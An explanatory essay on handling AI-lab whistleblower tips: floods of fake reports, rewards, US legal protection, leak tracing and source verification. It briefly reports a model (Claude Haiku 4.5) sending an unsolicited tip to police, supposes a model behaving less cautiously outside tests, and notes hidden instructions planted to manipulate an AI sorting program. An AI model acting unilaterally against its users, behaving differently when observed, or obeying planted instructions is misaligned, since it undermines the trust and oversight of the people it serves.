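People seldom use a reporting channel the way its designers expect. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Each took between 90 minutes and three hours to research, with 58 fields filled in from interviews, news reports and academic work.

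At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. Half went first to someone inside it, but at least 25 eventually reported to an outside party. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. A recipient can therefore ask whether a claimant raised the matter internally and how the company reacted, which may provide details to check later. Not having reported internally is little reason to doubt a claimant, since half of these real whistleblowers went outside first.

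At least 26 of them seemed to act partly for moral reasons, at least ten had a grudge, and eight acted partly for money. A recipient who dismissed everyone with a grudge would have turned away at least a third of the group. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and at least four received death threats.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, that most of the cases are American, and that famous cases are over-represented. Only four people sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to the focus on famous cases, since stories with a named hero are more likely to be included. Even in an unbiased sample, four out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 30%.

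A more serious gap for recipients is that the study includes no known impostors. It can show that genuine whistleblowers often have grudges, but not whether fabricators have them more often, so recipients can't use it to judge how much a grudge should count against a claim.

### When thousands of reports arrive

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of them, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 of the previous year's roughly 25,000. Without their tips, the number rose from fewer than 11,000 to about 15,000, an increase of more than a third and a much faster rise than in the total.

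The SEC could discount the tips from those two people because it could tell which tips came from the same sender. In an anonymous inbox, the tips might have looked like they came from 12,000 worried employees. Anonymous credentials that attach the same code to every message from one account would let the recipient count the senders, but no AI lab's staff have them.

The SEC made awards to 48 people that year. Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that it made 65 in the year to September 2026, worth more than $158 million in total. These figures are a poor guide to how many tips were honest, because the SEC pays only when a case brings sanctions above $1 million, often years after the tip, so many true reports earn nothing. Beri and Baker cite complaints that the programme has only 30 to 50 staff. If the staff split 27,000 tips a year equally, each would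 handle between 540 and 900.

Software developers have already dealt with a flood of AI-written reports. The volunteers behind curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who found security faults in it. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Three or four members of a seven-person team reviewed each report, often for half an hour or more. At that rate, each real fault took at least 30 hours of work. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

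AI also helped people find real faults. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of problems he had found with AI tools, which led to dozens of fixes. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have excluded some of the most useful ones.

Curl's situation differs from that of AI labs in two ways. Its developers could check a disputed report against their own code, but a regulator can't do that with an allegation about a lab's private records, so each false report could take longer to dismiss. But a bug hunter could hope for payment within weeks, while someone who invents a story for the SEC would wait years and almost certainly receive no award.

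### What would reduce the flood, and at what cost?

A refundable deposit would hurt mass senders most. If a channel took $50 per report and kept it after a rejection, a spammer who sent 1,000 reports and had 99% rejected would lose $49,500. A genuine insider with a 30% chance of rejection would lose $15 on average. Lab employees can afford that, but a card payment or bank transfer attaches a name to the report. A $50 deposit also would not deter an intelligence service.

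Bug-bounty platforms also score people on how often their earlier reports were right. Whistleblowers usually report only once, so nearly all of them would start with no score. A lawyer or support group can vouch for them instead, and AIWI helps insiders find legal advice that is often free. But the insider must then trust one more person with their name, and vouching risks repeating the Curveball case, in which everyone in the chain assumed that somebody else had checked the source.

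A channel can ask for less by staging its questions. It might start with how the person knows, what kind of job they do and which record or test would confirm the story, then ask for more only if the answers are promising. The tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to Philadelphia police would probably have failed at the first follow-up, because the model left no contact details. A determined impostor could have an AI agent answer for weeks, so later questions need to be about non-public facts that the recipient can check. Every extra round of questions gives the lab another chance to notice the source. Long silences may also discourage sources. In at least 12 of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, the person doubted that anyone would act on the report.

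Automated sorting harms an honest insider only if the program discards their report by mistake. Suppose 10,000 reports arrive and 50 are from real insiders. A program that keeps 95% of the real reports and discards 90% of the rest would leave about 1,040 to read. Nearly 5% of those would be genuine, compared with 0.5% before sorting. At 20 minutes a report, staff would save about 3,000 hours.

They would also lose two or three real insiders and probably never find out. A random check of 500 discarded reports would have only about a 13% chance of including even one of theirs. Staff could measure the loss better by asking colleagues to write realistic insider reports, adding them to the queue and counting how many are discarded.

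The sorting program should rank reports by their content rather than their polish, since AI-text detectors often misclassify text by non-native writers. A sender can also hide instructions in a document to get the program to rank it highly. A recipient should never sort complaints about a lab with a chatbot hosted by that lab, because that would send the complaints to the accused company's servers. Running a downloadable model on the recipient's own computer avoids this.

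### Do rewards attract fakes?

Curl's experience suggests that rewards attract junk reports. Beri and Baker, who want AI whistleblowers to receive a share of any fine, accept that rewards create an incentive to send false tips, but argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they lead to fines. If they often did, companies would expect punishment whether or not they obeyed the law, so they would have less reason to obey it. An office that almost never acts on false tips can tolerate many of them.

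They are right about the companies' incentives, but someone still has to read the tips. A chatbot can write a tip in a minute, so even a tiny chance of a large payment may seem worth a try.

The SEC's rules remove much of that temptation. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects, and only if the tip led to a successful case. By Spence's reasoning, such a reward separates honest people from liars fairly well, because it is worth far more to someone whose story will survive an investigation. Someone could still send vague tips about many companies and claim a share when the SEC punishes one of them, but the SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three or more award claims that are frivolous or have no plausible connection to the case. It barred five people in fiscal 2025. It also refused awards to 275, though often for reasons that don't suggest dishonesty, such as a tip that investigators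 never used.

There is better evidence that rewards bring in genuine reports. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* cites a 2024 report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, which found that rewards encourage whistleblowing. The outlet campaigns for whistleblowers, but Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments that reached a similar conclusion. The experiments gave conflicting results on whether payment weakens people's moral motives. Pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could claim 15% to 25% of the money recovered told researchers in one study that their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, although people have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way.

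Many impostors aren't after a reward. The hackers who posed as an Anthropic employee were trying to get a login, and Russian operatives staged false accusers to create a scandal. Refusing to pay whistleblowers would not discourage either group, so a delayed reward that depends on the outcome seems worth offering to AI whistleblowers if the office offering it has the resources to read the tips.

### US federal protection in December 2026

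As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law in force written for AI whistleblowers. It has no general whistleblower law either, as Sayidali and colleagues explain. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Private-sector laws mostly protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. A lab employee who warns officials about a dangerous model may have no federal protection if no law has been broken.

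Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. The bill would protect current and former employees who report violations of law or failures to respond to substantial dangers from AI, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that an employee would need only a reasonable belief in what they reported, but would have to show that reporting it contributed to the retaliation. Remedies would include getting the job back and double back pay, and a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to punish a protected report.

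In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft, has its own version of them. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a narrower proposal for the defence bill that would protect disclosures about AI incidents inside the Pentagon. The House text, U.S. Congress' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still a bill on 8 December. Nobody can rely on the amendment unless the final version includes it and becomes law.

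Grassley's bill would also leave gaps. Gitau and colleagues support it but object that a company could defend itself by citing any response it had made to the danger, however weak. The bill would not clearly protect staff of outside evaluators against a lab whose models they test. It covers reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the press or outside safety organisations. Contact with such organisations was at issue when OpenAI dismissed researchers.

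Even supporters of whistleblowing disagree about whether to protect people who go public. In their analysis, Gitau and colleagues favor protecting public disclosure as a last resort. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on that analysis, decline to recommend such protection in a guide from the same month because it would be unprecedented in the US.

Back pay may also fall well short of what an employee stands to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, roughly half of it in equity, which the bill does not explicitly mention. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company.

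Better protection for whistleblowers would make identity checks more informative, because real employees would risk less by giving their names. For now, refusing to give a name is weak evidence that a claimant is an impostor.

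## How can checks be made without exposing the source?

To check a story, a recipient usually has to tell somebody part of it, and the lab can compare that part with its own records of who knew what. Even an anonymous claimant can lose their job because a reporter sent the lab a fair request for comment.

Some checks can expose the source without the researcher realising it. Suppose a claimant says that a certain string of letters switches on a hidden behaviour, and that eight people at the lab know the string. If a researcher types it into the lab's chatbot, it will appear in the lab's logs with an account name and a time. If the lab then searches for the string, it learns that one of the eight has probably talked. Adding hundreds of decoy strings would not help, because the lab knows which one to look for. Phoning the claimant's colleagues is also risky, because one of them may report the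 call.

### Reality Winner

In June 2017 the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a government contractor, for mailing a top secret NSA report on Russian hacking to the news site The Intercept. *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), written by an FBI agent, describes how investigators found her, though it does not name the NSA or The Intercept.

The news site contacted the agency on 30 May and gave it a copy of the report. The agency confirmed that the report was real and noticed creases in the pages, which suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report. It examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with the site. When Garrick spoke to her on 3 June, she admitted sending it.

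BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* describes those emails as a request for a podcast transcript and what looked like an automatic confirmation, so they had nothing to do with the leak.

Mic's *The 'Intercept' faces criticism after arrest of suspected NSA leaker Reality Winner* reports that, in a second enquiry, a journalist trying to authenticate the document told a government contractor that it had come by post from Augusta, where Winner lived. The contractor looked at photographs of it and alerted officials.

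Colour laser printers often add faint yellow dots that record the machine and the time of printing. The scan that The Intercept published contained these dots, and many people blamed the printer for exposing Winner. The published scan cannot have led the FBI to her, because the site published it on 5 June, two days after she had confessed. The copy that the agency received earlier may have had the dots too, though the affidavit does not mention them.

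How much the newsroom contributed is still disputed. Fortune (2017) reported that Barton Gellman, who had reported on Edward Snowden's documents, called its conduct a "catastrophic failure of source protection". According to the same article, the traces on work computers were a far bigger giveaway than the dots. The agency already had the print records but had no reason to search them until it learned of the leak, which it would have learned of from publication six days later. The six names would have been an obvious place to start even then. Winner would probably have been caught anyway, but the creased copy and the postmark made the search faster and narrower.

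The Intercept said in its *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) that it had received the report anonymously, and warned that the FBI's documents contained unproven assertions. A month later, its editor acknowledged that the site's practices had fallen short of its own standards. In 2018, a court sentenced Winner to five years and three months in prison.

### Canary traps and hidden marks

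A canary trap is a set of slightly different copies of a document, given to different people so that a leaked copy identifies the leaker. Elon Musk has said that Tesla caught a leaker in 2008 with emails that looked identical but each had a different pattern of one or two spaces between sentences.

A memo with 13 places where the author can choose between two wordings has 2¹³, or 8,192, possible versions, enough to give each employee of a 5,000-person lab a different one. If a reporter quotes a passage containing five of those choices, the lab can narrow the possible sources from 5,000 to about 156. A quotation containing ten of them narrows the list to about five people.

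Retyping a leaked memo removes odd spacing, and paraphrasing it removes distinctive wording, but neither removes facts that a lab has varied between copies to trace leaks. If one copy gives a test score of 61.4% and another gives 61.7%, publishing either figure points to the person who received that copy. Publishing "about 60%" is safer and gives readers nearly as much information. Planted differences can also make genuine documents look forged to a recipient who compares them, because two honest employees may send versions of the same memo that disagree.

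Hidden marks may also reveal a document when someone uploads it to a chatbot. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes hiding identifying codes in a document's characters and wording, so that an AI service can detect the file before its model reads it. In tests, each way of transferring a file either preserved a given kind of mark or destroyed it completely. The researchers designed the system to stop data theft and malware, and there is no public evidence that any lab uses it to find leakers. But a leaked memo could contain a hidden code, which is one more reason to keep it out of the accused lab's chatbot.

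### How do AI labs look for leakers?

OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT that can search its documents and its employees' Slack messages and emails to look for leakers. The security team reportedly gives it a published news story, and it finds files or channels containing the same information and lists who had access to them. This account comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which relays a report in The Information based on one person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether the system has caught anyone.

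Paraphrasing offers little protection against such a search, because a language model can match the same fact in different words. A recipient can still publish facts that appeared in many documents and leave out those from a single small channel.

Access rules affect how many people a leak investigation has to consider. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, anyone with access to its main code repository could see details of many unrelated projects. The company says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. Tighter controls make spying harder, but they also make a genuine whistleblower easier to identify, because fewer colleagues could have seen the same material.

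Employees' questions to chatbots can be used as evidence against them. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne reports that a court filing cites searches he made with an internal AI tool about executives' dealings with Saudi Arabia. Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026) reports that authorities also cited questions about building a recorder, which were asked through his spouse's chatbot account. Alfozan is accused of spying, not whistleblowing, and the charge is unproven. But an employee who asks the company's assistant how to contact a regulator would leave the same kind of record, and using a relative's account may not hide the questions.

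Labs do dismiss people for leaking. In early 2025 Meta told Quartz that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information, whatever their intent, and expected to dismiss more. It did not say what they had shared.

OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 shows why outsiders find such cases hard to judge. Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, but that it was unclear what either had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposedly confidential item in his memo was a planning timeline that OpenAI had already published, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. If he is right, anyone could have seen the timeline, so listing the people with access to it would not have narrowed a search for a source.

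Companies have also used false sources to find real ones. In 2006 investigators working for Hewlett-Packard posed as a disgruntled manager and emailed a reporter at the technology site CNET a supposed tip with a tracking file attached. They hoped she would forward it to her source on the company's board. A reporter who sends a new claimant's file to a trusted insider for an opinion could expose that insider in the same way.

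### Safer ways to check

The recipient should first ask the claimant how many people have seen the document, whether the lab records who opens it, and whether the claimant had an ordinary reason to open it. The two can then agree on which facts the recipient will put to the lab.

| Check | What it may reveal | Safer version | What the recipient loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the lab a document | Which copy leaked and how | Describe the substance and keep the file | The lab's help in spotting a forgery |
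| Ask a current colleague | That someone on the team is talking | Ask a former employee how such work is normally done | First-hand confirmation |
| Quote a striking sentence | The version and its reader | Paraphrase, and round any figures | Readers cannot judge the original words |
| Try a secret trigger on the lab's service | The trigger, the account and the time | Test downloaded weights, if the lab has published them | Sometimes the whole test |
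| Publish at once | That the source acted recently | Wait until more people know | Time, which matters if the danger is near |

Suppose a memo of 3 June reports that a model refuses harmful requests 30 percentage points less often in ordinary conversation than in tests. A reporter can ask the lab about this without mentioning the memo or its date: "Has the company found that this model is less cautious outside tests, and has it told customers?" The question gives the lab a fair chance to answer, and it could have come from any of several sources. If the lab simply denies it, the reporter may need to ask about a specific figure, but should get the claimant's agreement first.

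Withholding the document from the lab also makes a forgery harder to detect. The lab's staff might have seen at once that the memo used the wrong template or named a team that did not exist. A reporter can partly make up for this by showing a former employee retyped extracts, though that person would have to judge the content without the layout.

Regulators that can demand records can do better by asking for every safety test report from a three-month period. The lab then hands over the disputed report along with dozens of others, without learning which one a claimant mentioned.

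### Is the recipient real?

An insider also has to check who is receiving the information. In 2019 someone set up a fake copy of *The Guardian*'s SecureDrop page. It collected sources' codenames and offered an Android app that could give an attacker control of a phone. Anyone with a stolen codename could have read a reporter's messages to the source and replied as the source.

Criminals and state-backed groups have posed as several kinds of recipient. The FBI warned in 2025 that it had received more than 100 reports of fraudsters claiming to work for its internet crime complaint centre. In late 2019 hackers whom security researchers linked to Iran posed as a *Wall Street Journal* reporter to an Iranian-born academic in Germany and asked for his password as part of an interview request. The group that posed as an Anthropic employee in 2026 could have approached a lab's staff similarly.

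Law enforcement has also impersonated journalists. In 2007 an FBI agent posing as an Associated Press journalist sent a link that installed tracking software to a teenager suspected of making bomb threats against a school in Washington state. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2016 that FBI policy in 2007 had not prohibited the impersonation.

The closest case to an employer's deception involves the film producer Harvey Weinstein. *The New Yorker* reported in 2017 that his representatives had hired the private intelligence company Black Cube, partly to learn what his accusers planned to disclose. An operative used a false name and posed as a women's rights advocate to befriend the actress Rose McGowan, who was writing a memoir. No public case shows an AI lab doing this to its staff, but an anxious employee would welcome a sympathetic campaigner just as readily.

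#### How each side can check the other

The recipient should prove its identity first, because a newspaper or regulator is already public and gives away nothing by doing so. An insider can check it in several steps, on a personal device away from the office:

1. Find the contact details by typing the organisation's known web address, and ignore links in messages.
2. Contact the person again by a second route, such as the newsroom's published switchboard number. If that seems risky, the insider can ask the reporter to include a harmless agreed word in a post on their established public account.
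3. Compare key fingerprints before sending anything sensitive.

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a public encryption key. An impostor can intercept messages between an insider and a reporter by giving each a false key, then pass the messages along so that both conversations look normal. But the insider then has the impostor's key, and that key's fingerprint will not match the one on the newspaper's website. The messaging app Signal combines both people's fingerprints into a 60-digit safety number that they can compare.

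Both people should compare every digit. If an insider checks only the first six digits of a simple fingerprint, an impostor can generate keys until those digits match, which takes about a million attempts on average. A complete match shows only that both people have the same keys, so it offers no protection if the insider copied the fingerprint from a fake website.

Insiders can limit the damage when these checks fail by putting less in their first message, so that an impostor who intercepts it learns little. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of whistleblower support groups, asks insiders who want help choosing a group to leave out all details of their concern and to stay anonymous or provide a private Signal account. It explains that this first conversation has no legal privilege, so a court could later obtain it.

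### When a real insider is called a fake

Once everyone knows that recordings and documents are easy to fake, a guilty person can more plausibly dismiss real ones. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend."

The main experimental evidence comes from the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, and some also saw an invented response in which the politician dismissed the story as false. The dismissal raised support for the politician when the report was in text, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing, but it had little effect when there was a video.

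Most leaks from AI labs are text, the weaker medium in that result. Video may also persuade people less now than it did in the experiments, which took place before an amateur could make a convincing live fake in about an hour. The effect may be smaller for companies, though, because a lab's customers lack the party loyalties that voters have.

Calling something AI-generated can reduce belief in it even if the label is wrong. The researchers Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the US and UK. Participants rated headlines labelled AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true and written by people. Labelling a headline false lowered its rating about three times as much.

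Tesla's lawyers tried a version of this defence in 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. They would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system were real, partly because he is a frequent subject of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling" and said Musk should answer questions about the statements under oath. Some of them came from a public conference, where a large audience could vouch for them, unlike a memo that eight people have read.

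There is no well-documented case of an AI lab dismissing a genuine insider as an AI fake. If a lab does this, the recipient can ask it which facts are false, since "that document is not ours" may be true of a retyped copy whose contents are accurate. A signed email or a test that others can repeat is harder to dismiss than a screenshot, so recipients should secure that evidence before they approach the lab.

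### Should recipients insist on a name?

Many editors want to know who a source is even if readers never will. *The New York Times* requires at least one editor to know an anonymous source's identity. A name lets a reporter look for a work history, a grudge or a false biography, as it did with Jaime Phillips. Asking for a name was enough to drive off the food-delivery hoaxer.

Being able to question a source can also make it easier to protect them, whether or not reporters know who the source is. The Intercept, by its own account, did not know who had sent it the NSA report, so it could not ask how many people had printed the report or whether the sender had ever emailed the site from work. An anonymous inbox that allowed replies would have let its reporters ask.

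The argument against insisting on a source's name is that a promise of confidentiality may not keep it secret. Judith Miller, a *New York Times* reporter, spent 85 days in jail in 2005 for refusing to testify about a source. In January 2026, FBI agents investigating a government contractor searched the home of the *Washington Post* reporter Hannah Natanson and took her phone and two laptops. A lab employee who knows about such searches has good reason to withhold their name even from an honest reporter.

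Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of genuine insiders would give their name when asked and 10% of impostors would give a stolen one. If a newsroom had 4 genuine insiders among 200 claimants and rejected everyone who refused, it would lose two or three of the four. About 20 impostors would remain, so about 7.5% of the remaining claimants would be genuine. The newsroom would still have to check that each remaining claimant was the employee they named, perhaps by contacting that employee through a route the lab could not see.

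Nobody knows what share of insiders would refuse. It is probably higher than in Beri and Baker's famous cases and lower than among Psst's clients, who chose a service that offers anonymity.

Requiring a name at first contact therefore seems a poor rule, since many tests and inquiries can start without one. Requiring it is much more reasonable when a reporter is about to publish an accusation that depends on the claimant's word. Even then, the reporter may not need to know the name, since a lawyer can check the claimant's identity and employment and confirm both without revealing it.
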